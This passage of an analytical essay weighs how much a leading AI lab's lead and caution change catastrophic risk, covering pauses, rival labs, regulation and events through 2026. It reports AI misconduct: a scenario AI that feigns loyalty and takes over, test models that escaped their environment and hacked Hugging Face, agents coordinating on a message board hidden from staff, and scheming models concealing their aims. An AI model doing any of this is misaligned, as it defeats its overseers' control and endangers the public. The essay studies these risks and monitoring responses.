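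*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that progress might slow within a couple of weeks of the handoff, because aligned AI would recognise that the pace endangered humanity and might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown. But Greenblatt warns that the company might ignore the AI's advice, or order it to go as fast as possible. He imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of takeover, to a 20% chance with no risk. A lab with leaders like these could complete a careful pause and then lose much of its benefit.

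### Six months, spent in full

As an illustration, suppose a lab with a six-month lead stops all capability work and spends the entire lead on safety, keeping none of it for after the handoff. If AI makes every part of safety research five times as fast, the lab can do 30 months' worth of ordinary safety research in that time.

A fivefold speed-up is consistent with the roadmap's rule of thumb that the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research labour raised to the power of 0.6. If AI makes that labour 15 times as productive, safety research goes about five times as fast. Safety research speeds up less than the labour does because its results are harder to check.

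Now suppose that half of ordinary safety research consists of people checking results and making sure they understand them, and that AI can't make this part any faster. The overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / a)

where h is the share of the work that people must do at their own pace and a is how much AI speeds up the rest. With h at one half and a at 5, the speed-up is about 1.7, and the six months produce ten months' worth of research. If AI did its half 50 times as fast, the total would rise to just under 12 months, and no AI, however fast, could raise it above 12.

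If the lab kept one month in reserve, it would get 25 months' worth of research in the first case and a little over eight in the second. Neither total shows how much the risk of catastrophe would fall, because nobody knows how much research alignment requires. If it required 25 years' worth, the lab would have to work 50 times as fast as usual to finish in six months, which it couldn't do while people had to check half the work.

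Greenblatt's plan for a rushed company ends in a handoff to AI, mainly because he expects the most important bottleneck until then to be the time people need to understand and verify things. AI that no longer had to wait for people might do decades' worth of research in a few months. But if the AI was scheming, the lab would have given up its best chance of finding out.

### Letting rivals overtake

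The company could also stop improving its AI and let its rivals overtake it, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". It could then put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whichever lab reached the handoff. Such a sacrifice would also show governments and competitors that the company really was worried.

The usual objection is that the new leader might not use the methods. Greenblatt and Larsen take this seriously but point out that it is a convenient belief for a leading company. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to fall behind on purpose, though they think it plausible that doing so will seem obviously right in hindsight.

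A company that paused for its entire lead would give up its influence over how the most advanced AI enters the world, and would rely on rivals to adopt what it had learned. They might do so gladly if alignment took little extra work, but if it slowed them down by several months, they would have the same reasons to refuse that the first company had for not pausing. A lab that paused for only part of its lead could still use its own methods.

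### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and others, shows what a leading lab's choice might change. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its domestic rivals, and a Chinese lab that stole one of its models is closer behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find suggestive but inconclusive evidence that its newest AI is deceiving them, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

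In the "race" ending, the lab makes some superficial fixes and continues. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually takes over and kills almost everyone. *Types of Handoff to AIs* places the point of no return at around September 2027. For several months after that, executives and politicians still argue about what to do and give orders, which the AI obeys because it is pretending to be loyal.

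In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the AI, brings in outside researchers and confirms that it has been working against OpenBrain. The company shuts it down and builds a safer line of models whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, though the committee ends up with extraordinary power.

Since the endings start with the same company, lead and evidence, the difference between them comes from the decision. *AI 2027* therefore clearly illustrates how a leader's choice could be decisive, but it isn't evidence that a real pause would work, because the scenario makes the problem discoverable and fixable in the time available. In another version, the outside researchers could have found nothing in three months, or the safer models could have been too weak to compete.

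OpenBrain also relies on more than its own lead. As the Chinese lab catches up, the US government transfers other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, so the successful ending is more like Plan B than Plan C. The employees affect the final decision, though they don't make it. The safety team gathers the evidence, and a whistleblower tells the press. A lab with a worse culture might never have put the question to the committee.

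### How much lead is there?

A lab can't plan a pause sensibly without some idea of its lead. Suppose it believes it is six months ahead, and decides to pause for five months and keep one in reserve. If its real lead is four months, its rival will catch up a month before the pause ends. The lab won't expect this if the rival keeps its best models in-house. If the lab instead underestimates its lead, it might rush the handoff when it had several more months to prepare. Leaders who dislike pausing have an incentive to underestimate the lead.

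If Anthropic and OpenAI are as close as their public models suggest, neither has a lead of even one month, the low end of the roadmap's range. American labs as a group may still have a lead over China worth spending on safety.

### Leaks

During a pause, the company's most valuable model may sit on its servers for months. If a rival with enough chips steals it in the second month, the company loses the rest of its lead, and the rival may not plan to pause. The roadmap therefore prioritizes preventing model theft over other security work. Researchers who want to continue capability work may also take their knowledge to a competitor.

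Bostrom warns that a pause may push AI development towards less scrupulous organisations or less cooperative countries. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap forward when it ends, giving people less time to adapt than steady progress would. Pausing too early can also make people less willing to accept a pause later, when it would be more useful.

Safety research can add to the same problem. To hand off safely, a lab needs AI that reasons well about hard questions whose answers are difficult to check. Training for this would also make the AI more generally capable, and Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge that it might speed up the takeoff. A lab could therefore believe it had stopped capability work while still doing some of it.

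### Investors

A company can keep selling its existing models during a pause, but some customers will leave when a competitor offers something better. During a six-month pause, Anthropic would still have to pay its enormous bills for computing power, possibly just as its product fell behind. Shareholders who had invested because they expected Anthropic to use its AI to build better AI might reasonably object if it stopped that work, even if it had promised in writing to pause.

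Investors would also have trouble seeing what they were paying for. Greenblatt expects ordinary commercial pressure to produce some of the necessary safety work, since customers want AI that does difficult jobs properly. But a scheming model that hides its aims can look as good to a customer as an honest one, and perhaps better. The company would be giving up billions of dollars in sales to look for a fault that might not exist and that few buyers would notice. Its leaders would need to care about this fault for reasons other than profit, and to have enough control over the company to act.

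### Whether a few months are enough

Some people would want much more time for the handoff. A comment on *The checklist* proposes aiming for more than three years between AI that could replace top human experts and the point where competition forces a lab to build something substantially smarter. Three years is four times the longest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author agrees that making AI philosophically competent enough for the handoff may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wishes the team had thought about the problem more carefully.

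Even a pause of a few months could be enough to catch an obvious fault, especially if progress is fastest at the start, as Bostrom expects. It would help less with a fault that required a new theory or years of watching how AI behaves in unfamiliar situations. If the pause revealed such a fault, the lab could warn governments and ask for more time, but it would depend on them to provide it.

A lab that overruns its lead even slightly could fall far behind. Davidson and Houlden thought it quite possible that an intelligence explosion would compress three years of progress into four months. At that pace, if a lab used up its whole lead and then needed two more months, a rival could gain a year and a half of ordinary progress in the meantime.

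## What can one careful lab change in a close race?

A lab that is level with its rivals can't gain much safety by slowing down, because it has almost no lead to give up. A simple calculation suggests that its scruples still make a difference unless most of the other labs are very dangerous. If most of them are, the calculation roughly supports the view some people hold of close races, that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone.

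### The risk from five labs

Suppose that several labs each have some chance of causing a global catastrophe, that any of them could do it alone, and that their chances are independent. The world avoids disaster only if every lab does, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the first lab's chance of causing a catastrophe, p₂ the second's, and so on. If one lab becomes more careful, the total falls by

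cut in that lab's own risk × chance that every other lab avoids disaster

If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 41%. If one of them cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 35%. That nine-point cut lowers the total by only six points because there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four labs would cause a catastrophe anyway.

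If the other four labs each have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that all of them avoid one is only about 6%, and the same care lowers the total risk by about half a percentage point. A single reckless rival reduces the benefit of that care much less. With one rival at 50% and three at 10%, the careful lab lowers the total risk by about three points, from 67% to 64%.

If the fifth lab didn't exist, the total risk from the other four would be 34.4%, slightly lower than the 35.0% with a very careful fifth lab. A careful lab that joins the race therefore adds to the danger unless it also makes other labs safer. But persuading just one rival to cut its risk from 10% to 9% would more than make up the difference. If the fifth lab stayed at 10% but persuaded all four rivals to go from 10% to 8%, it would reduce the total risk nearly as much as by cutting its own risk to 1%.

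### Shared flaws and unequal labs

Real labs' failures are probably correlated. In October 2025 Anthropic used Petri, its automated tool for finding deception and other bad behaviour, to test 14 leading models. It found problems in all of them, including its own models and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Most of these problems were far from catastrophic, but labs that train their models in similar ways may also share more serious flaws.

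As an extreme case, suppose all five labs use the standard training method, and there is a 10% chance that this method produces AI that eventually turns on people. Either all the labs fail or none does, so the total risk is 10%, rather than the 41% it would be if their risks were independent. A lab that fixed only its own model would leave the total risk at 10%, because the other four could still fail. But if it told the others how to fix theirs and they listened, it could remove the whole risk. Shared flaws therefore make it less useful for a lab to fix only its own model and more useful for it to share its research.

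Dangerous models might also make one another more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that several escaped AI systems might exchange code and strategies, and that an attacker might combine two models with different strengths. One lab's care would then be worth more than the formula implies. Some smaller harms grow with the number of users. A lab that stops its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, for example, protects its own customers whatever its rivals do.

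The formula also assumes that any lab can ruin the world and that no other lab can stop it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and previously ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is more hopeful. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), he imagines "safe actors" becoming numerous enough to slow or stop the unsafe ones, partly with the help of their own AI. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won. But one careful lab among five equal labs has only 20% of the resources. Karnofsky also acknowledges that attack might be so much easier than defence that well-behaved AI would fail to protect people even if it greatly outnumbered the other kind, although he doesn't expect this.

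### How rivals react

Rivals may also change their behaviour in response to one another. By October 2025, thirteen companies had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these considered competitors' models when assessing risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

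Williams and colleagues warn that this approach can let the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. A reckless lab would then add risk both through its own AI and by giving other labs a reason to relax their safeguards. Those labs would also have to judge from outside how capable the reckless lab's model was and how well its safeguards worked. If they overestimated its capabilities or underestimated its safeguards, they could weaken their own safeguards without good reason, and competition would tempt them to make both mistakes.

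Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to "make a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and would cost no more. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

Karnofsky doubts that other labs would copy a slowdown. He told Wiblin that many of the people involved in AI development don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, and would be delighted to have a better chance of winning if Anthropic slowed down. He therefore doesn't see it as a coordination problem in which everyone would like to go slower if the others did. He thinks that even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly, and the world would be worse off overall. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large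 financial stake in the company, which he discloses, and his argument supports staying in the race. Critics reply that Anthropic's presence makes everyone else race harder. The formula omits this effect, which is hard to measure.

Formal race models suggest that labs may end up equally careless even if they care about different things. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) describes a game in which looser restrictions make a technology both more powerful and more dangerous. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all choose the same restrictions.

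### Ten people at a careless lab

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research on AI control, which means preventing AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company that talks about AI risk from time to time, but where only about ten employees take misalignment seriously. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and very little political influence. Anything they introduce must use few resources and be easy to comply with, because the company will drop it if it gets in other people's way. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially.

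What careful labs should do depends on how close the race is. In Shlegeris's first case, an irresponsible company has a clear lead. Careful labs that trail it should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader can use over making their own AI safer. The leader's AI is the most dangerous, and the ten people can help bring outside research into the company.

In the second case, several companies have equally powerful AI and some of them are irresponsible. The ten people at an irresponsible company should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe, and leave research that benefits everyone to the careful labs, whose AI is just as good. The race in 2026 is closer to this case because Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level, though people disagree about which companies are irresponsible.

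This affects where careful people should work. Suppose there are only two labs, one with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other with a 5% chance, and that a good safety team can cut either lab's risk by a fifth. The team would lower the total risk by 9.5 percentage points at the reckless lab, but by only half a point at the careful one. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave companies that have very few safety staff, and makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more careful person matters less.

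The calculation assumes that the team would be as effective at a company that didn't want its help, which several people who replied to Shlegeris disputed. One, drawing on experience at Google, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder, and that even finding out what other teams are doing means bothering them. This critic also thought 3% of the computing power was far too high. At a company with a thousand researchers, the team's ten members would be 1% of the research staff, and they might get only 0.3% of the computing power because their work was less useful to the company than other people's.

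Others thought the company might restrict what the team could find out, keep the team from publishing evidence of danger, stop hiring people who worried about misalignment, or move its most important work to a small trusted group. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual determination and political skill. The sceptic accepted that even 0.3% of the computing power could support useful research, and that checking records of what the company's AI had done might not disrupt many people. Both sides agreed that ten people could do something but disagreed about how much, and neither had measurements from a company like the one Shlegeris described.

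### Safety methods that rivals can afford

A lab with very little discretion can still develop safety methods cheap enough for its rivals to adopt. Karnofsky compares this to a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded to persuade grocers and fast-food companies to stop selling eggs from caged hens. The companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He estimates that they have kept about half of their pledges, maybe more. But it is much easier to check whether a supermarket sells cage-free eggs than whether a lab's safeguards work.

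The best example in AI is the use of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic introduced strong versions in May 2025 to comply with its own policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since adopted similar ones. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also claim that classifiers block dangerous answers about biology, though the essay questions whether the companies' safety claims are valid.

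In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the cost of classifiers at around 5% of the cost of running the models. Rivals can afford this, but the figure leaves out much of the work. In his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes how people across Anthropic had to build the classifiers into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure other companies selling Anthropic's models used the classifiers too. He is confident that Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without its scaling policy, but unsure whether it was worth the effort.

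It is harder to tell how much Anthropic influenced its rivals. Their models were becoming dangerous at around the same time as Anthropic's, and no company wants its chatbot to help a terrorist. OODA Loop's *All it will take is one screw-up* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all increasing their work on biological safeguards. Anthropic may have shown the others that the method was practical, but they might have adopted something similar anyway.

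Anthropic has also given Petri away. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research, and Anthropic later handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people at other companies would see its results as neutral. According to the *Petri* launch announcement, Anthropic used similar automated testing in a joint project with OpenAI, which shows that rivals will sometimes cooperate on safety tests. But when Anthropic handed Petri over, it didn't name any rival lab that used the tool regularly.

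### Evidence of danger

A lab with some of the most capable models can discover dangers before outsiders do, and publish the evidence. Anthropic had hoped that when its models crossed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it said that this had mostly not worked. Its models could now pass the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

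Karnofsky thinks AI might remain in this grey zone for a long time. If a lab paused while the evidence was this unclear, he expects most people would think it was crying wolf. The evidence might therefore be too weak to persuade rivals just when a careful lab most wanted them to stop.

More obvious dangers seem more persuasive. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it had been hard to convince policymakers and companies that AI needed special treatment while it still looked like an ordinary technology. By then, Mythos's ability to find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks and hospitals was public, and the White House had ordered its voluntary review of new models. But publishing such evidence also shows less careful labs what is possible.

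### Example and recruitment

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had often led other companies in this way and sometimes followed them.

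The timing fits this account, but Anthropic's example was not the only influence. In 2023, before joining Anthropic, Karnofsky had worked with METR to develop and promote the idea of such policies. The Seoul summit also put pressure on companies. Anthropic probably made it easier for its rivals to agree, since they could see that a competitor had a policy and was still in business.

However, they may not have agreed to very much. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, argues that no leading lab had published an adequate plan for preventing a catastrophe. Companies could therefore copy one another's policies without becoming much safer.

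A lab can also set a bad example. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise* reports. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting Anthropic's new risk reports. A week later, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen* (2026) described AI companies as relaxing their safeguards in the race to be first.

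Karnofsky thinks a reputation for responsibility also helps a lab recruit, which puts pressure on its rivals to become more responsible. But he expects that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals could more easily hire people who want to work on the most advanced AI. If both claims are right, a careful lab attracts people partly because it stays near the front. Hiring from rivals can also do harm. If a careful lab hires the few people at a reckless rival who would have objected to a dangerous decision, it becomes a little safer, but the rival may become much more dangerous.

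### Regulation

A law can apply even to reckless companies, while the other ways of influencing rivals work best on companies that already care about safety or their reputation. In the five-lab example, a rule that reduced every lab's risk from 10% to 8% would lower the total risk to about 34%, slightly lower than if one lab cut its own risk to 1%.

There is good evidence that voluntary policies have influenced the law. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as Anthropic and others were already doing. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* predicted in 2023 that voluntary policies would make effective regulation easier. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a lot about whether a safety measure is practical, so it is much easier to require something that labs already do.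 A careful lab can therefore influence its rivals by proving that a measure is practical and then supporting a law that requires everyone to adopt it.

So far this has worked mainly for disclosure. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no government was close to requiring specific, ambitious safety measures, or a pause under certain conditions. Copying what labs already do may even make such requirements harder to introduce, because no lab has shown that it can pause for several months and stay competitive.

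Critics think careful labs should have asked for more from the start. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one argued that people worried about AI should have tried to persuade governments to slow it down, instead of putting so much talent and money into tests and conditional promises. Another wanted Anthropic to say loudly that competition was forcing it to abandon measures that were good for human survival. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political support for an immediate slowdown, but more for rules like those in the voluntary policies. But leading labs can influence that support, since politicians listen to them. GovAI similarly said that if Anthropic believed competition was the problem, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

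### Time for rules and imitation

Nearly all of these methods work better in a slow takeoff, because people need time to copy a safeguard, check evidence or pass a law. OpenAI published its first safety framework about three months after Anthropic published its own. California's law took effect in January 2026, more than two years after Anthropic's framework. If AI research moved at ten times its ordinary pace, more than twenty years of ordinary progress would happen in that time.

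Suppose rivals need six months to adopt a new safety method. If a lab invents the method at the start of a four-year takeoff, its rivals will use it for three and a half years. If the takeoff lasts four months, they will adopt it too late unless the lab shared it beforehand. Someone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has reason to value safeguards that labs already use over research they might share later. Even at the present pace, testing is falling behind. Some outside testers told Axios that they were getting much less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

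But a slow takeoff also gives more labs time to build dangerous AI. If the number of labs in the example grew from five to ten, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would rise from 41% to 65%. Imitation and regulation would have to cut every lab's risk roughly in half to bring the total back to 41%.

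## What have labs done with their leads, and what have they promised to do?

AI labs have several times held back a finished model, but they have rarely stopped work on the next one. A lab that holds back a model loses sales and perhaps its place in the market, but its lead in capability doesn't necessarily shrink, because its own engineers can keep using the model and rivals can't train on the model's answers. Stopping development does reduce the lead, and the clearest example is OpenAI's two-week partial pause in August 2026.

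### GPT-4 and the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

Anthropic probably led in having a good chatbot, not in the underlying technology, since OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022. Because of its decision, Anthropic missed the chance to launch the first famous chatbot, and OpenAI has had far more consumers ever since. The decision may have delayed the commercial race by a few months, but Anthropic couldn't prevent OpenAI from starting it.

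OpenAI was much further ahead with GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of safety testing and adjustment. Google and Anthropic didn't release models of roughly the same quality until February and March 2024. OpenAI therefore used about seven months of its roughly eighteen-month lead before releasing GPT-4, and was still a year ahead when it did.

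The delay in releasing GPT-4 gave outside experts time to look for dangerous answers and OpenAI time to train the model not to give them. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT during the delay, which probably sped up its rivals more than the delay slowed anything down. Forecasters OpenAI consulted had expected a further six-month delay to reduce the pressure on other labs, but OpenAI released the model without one. OpenAI also did not fully control the release. Microsoft, its main investor, put GPT-4 into the Bing search engine a month before OpenAI announced the model, and the resulting chatbot threatened some users.

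### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic explained that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On CyberGym, a test of this ability, Mythos scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous model. It also found an unnoticed flaw in video software that its creators had tested more than five million times.

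Anthropic instead shared a version of Mythos through Project Glasswing. The Star's *Latest Anthropic AI model finds cracks in software defences* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, Broadcom, two cybersecurity companies and the Linux Foundation among the participants. The partners would use the model to find and fix security holes in their own products before attackers had equally capable AI. Anyone who used those products would benefit from the fixes without having access to Mythos.

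This case shows the effect of lab culture unusually clearly, because no rule settled the matter. The White House didn't set up its review of new models until later, and Anthropic's current safety policy has no capability threshold for hacking. Of its four thresholds, two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI that might sabotage people's work, and one is for automated research.

Anthropic's lead is hard to measure because it depends on which rival and which ability are compared. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. OpenAI was much closer. It introduced its own restricted cybersecurity model on 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, according to FoxxeLabs' *The Safety Paradox*,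 though this doesn't mean the two models were equally good.

By July, OpenAI certainly had models that could do serious damage. During a test, some of them broke out of their controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, another unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in cyber capabilities therefore lasted between a week and four months.

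The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine recent Anthropic actions that seemed to conflict with its talk of caution. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had been good for safety and very costly to the company, including the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

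A shortage of chips may have been one of them. Second Thoughts found that Anthropic's services were breaking down very often that spring, and that attempts to free up computing capacity had accidentally made its coding product worse at least three times. A company that can't properly serve its existing customers loses less by not selling them another model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to build its successors. If that sped up their research, the restriction may have protected the company's lead as well as the public.

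The tightest restrictions lasted about two months. By mid-June customers had access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The defenders had started their work but were far from finished. In late August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. Large technology companies can patch their products within weeks, but a hospital may take years to replace old equipment.

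Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has since published research on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and "the spread of advanced cyber capabilities". The company evidently thinks these abilities are reaching other developers, as Stamos expected, although this doesn't show when any of them matched Mythos.

Glasswing gave some of the world's most important software companies a head start. How much credit Anthropic's culture deserves depends on what OpenAI would have done if it had built such a model first. OpenAI restricted its own model a week after Anthropic's announcement, and Astra in the autumn, so it might have done something similar. But by then Anthropic had shown that a lab could withhold its best model without losing its customers, and a company that released a comparable one to everybody would have looked reckless. OpenAI's decisions are therefore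 weak evidence of what it would have done if it had been first.

### The August 2026 lull

By mid-August, the leading labs seemed to have stopped pushing forward. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been holding models back, without any formal agreement. Siegler suggests the labs might have been frightened by their own models or run out of computing power. They might also have wanted to control their spending before going public, or to encourage regulation that would keep smaller competitors out.

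OpenAI's part in the lull is the best documented. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the newest models it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

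OpenAI staff said that before the attack, the AI agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that nobody at the company knew about. The company had monitored only what it considered its riskiest work. Under its new rules, if automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

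Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's safety policy, required the company to slow development of Astra until suitable safeguards were in place. OpenAI adopted this rule before it knew whether a pause would be convenient, which makes safety a more believable explanation for its slowdown than any of the alternatives, though pausing an expensive training run may also have helped its finances.

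None of this explains why other companies were quiet. Anthropic had released new models in June and improved versions at the start of September, so its apparent pause may have been just the normal interval between products. A few weeks without a major release is too short to tell much about an industry.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the pause may not have been the largest part. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the company could then run those models about a sixth less, which over a year is equivalent to losing two months, or about four times the length of the pause. This is an upper limit on the damage to research as a whole, because the monitoring doesn't cover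 everything OpenAI does with its chips. A permanent safeguard can use up more of a lead than a pause does, even though outsiders may pay more attention to the pause.

The brief lull ended on 1 September, when OpenAI said that it would soon release Astra widely but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. It warned that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Meanwhile, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic's updated models would interrupt customers 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity. Better-aimed safeguards can reduce interruptions without adding danger, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic had become careless. But customers had complained about refusals, and the company was preparing to go public.

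OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic when it paused, and there is no sign that it lost its position as a result. A lab in a close race can evidently pause for two weeks without falling behind, at least when its rival doesn't release something much better in that time. This doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI stopped for six months. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry needed tools for coordinating the pace of development between labs and countries.

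### Anthropic's pause on releases

On 30 November Anthropic announced a broader restriction of its own in an essay by Amodei. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It is too early to know how long the pause will last, what it will cost, or whether OpenAI will take Anthropic's customers in the meantime.

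The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic can still develop better models and use them in-house. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, though he wants the industry to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A pause on releases gives defenders time to prepare and keeps new models away from criminals. It does much less to reduce the risk of a software intelligence explosion, which would depend on models a lab uses for its own research.

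Amodei thinks leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices, but he also admits that it accelerates the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The early Claude and Mythos are reasonable evidence for this, but Anthropic mostly gave up sales in those cases. Neither case shows that it would let a competitor build more capable AI than its own.

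### Two labs with the same secret

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They made the discoveries separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a simple software patch won't remove them. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses.

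Anthropic had been much more open when less was at stake. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that independent cryptographers considered impractical. The company seems to publish such research unless it could already cause harm.

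Outsiders can't tell which lab was ahead, because the companies are also keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret. But for at least part of the autumn, both had the same kind of dangerous knowledge. Neither could have contained it alone, since Anthropic's silence would have protected nobody if OpenAI had published its method.

Suppose that each lab with such a secret has an independent 90% chance of keeping it for six months. The chance that it stays secret is then 81% with two labs and 59% with five. If one of the five were certain to keep it, the chance would rise only to about 66%. The two companies were aware of this problem. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and that if two groups made such discoveries within a few months, a third could well do the same.

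Anthropic and OpenAI therefore used the time to get people to change their systems. Both companies told the US government about the discovery, and on 2 December the National Security Agency urged the operators of sensitive American networks to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. The companies also moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. A senior official at Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

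The labs lost very little in sales by staying silent, since neither was selling the discovery, but their silence caused problems for other people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of contradictory warnings in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin's price plunged. Independent cryptographers also can't check a result they haven't seen, or look for related weaknesses that the labs missed.

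The case shows that labs can handle a danger responsibly without a lead if every lab that knows about it cooperates. But cooperation was easy here because a replacement for the weak cryptography already existed, the government was involved from early on, and neither company had to give up research progress to keep quiet.

### OpenAI's promises about rivals

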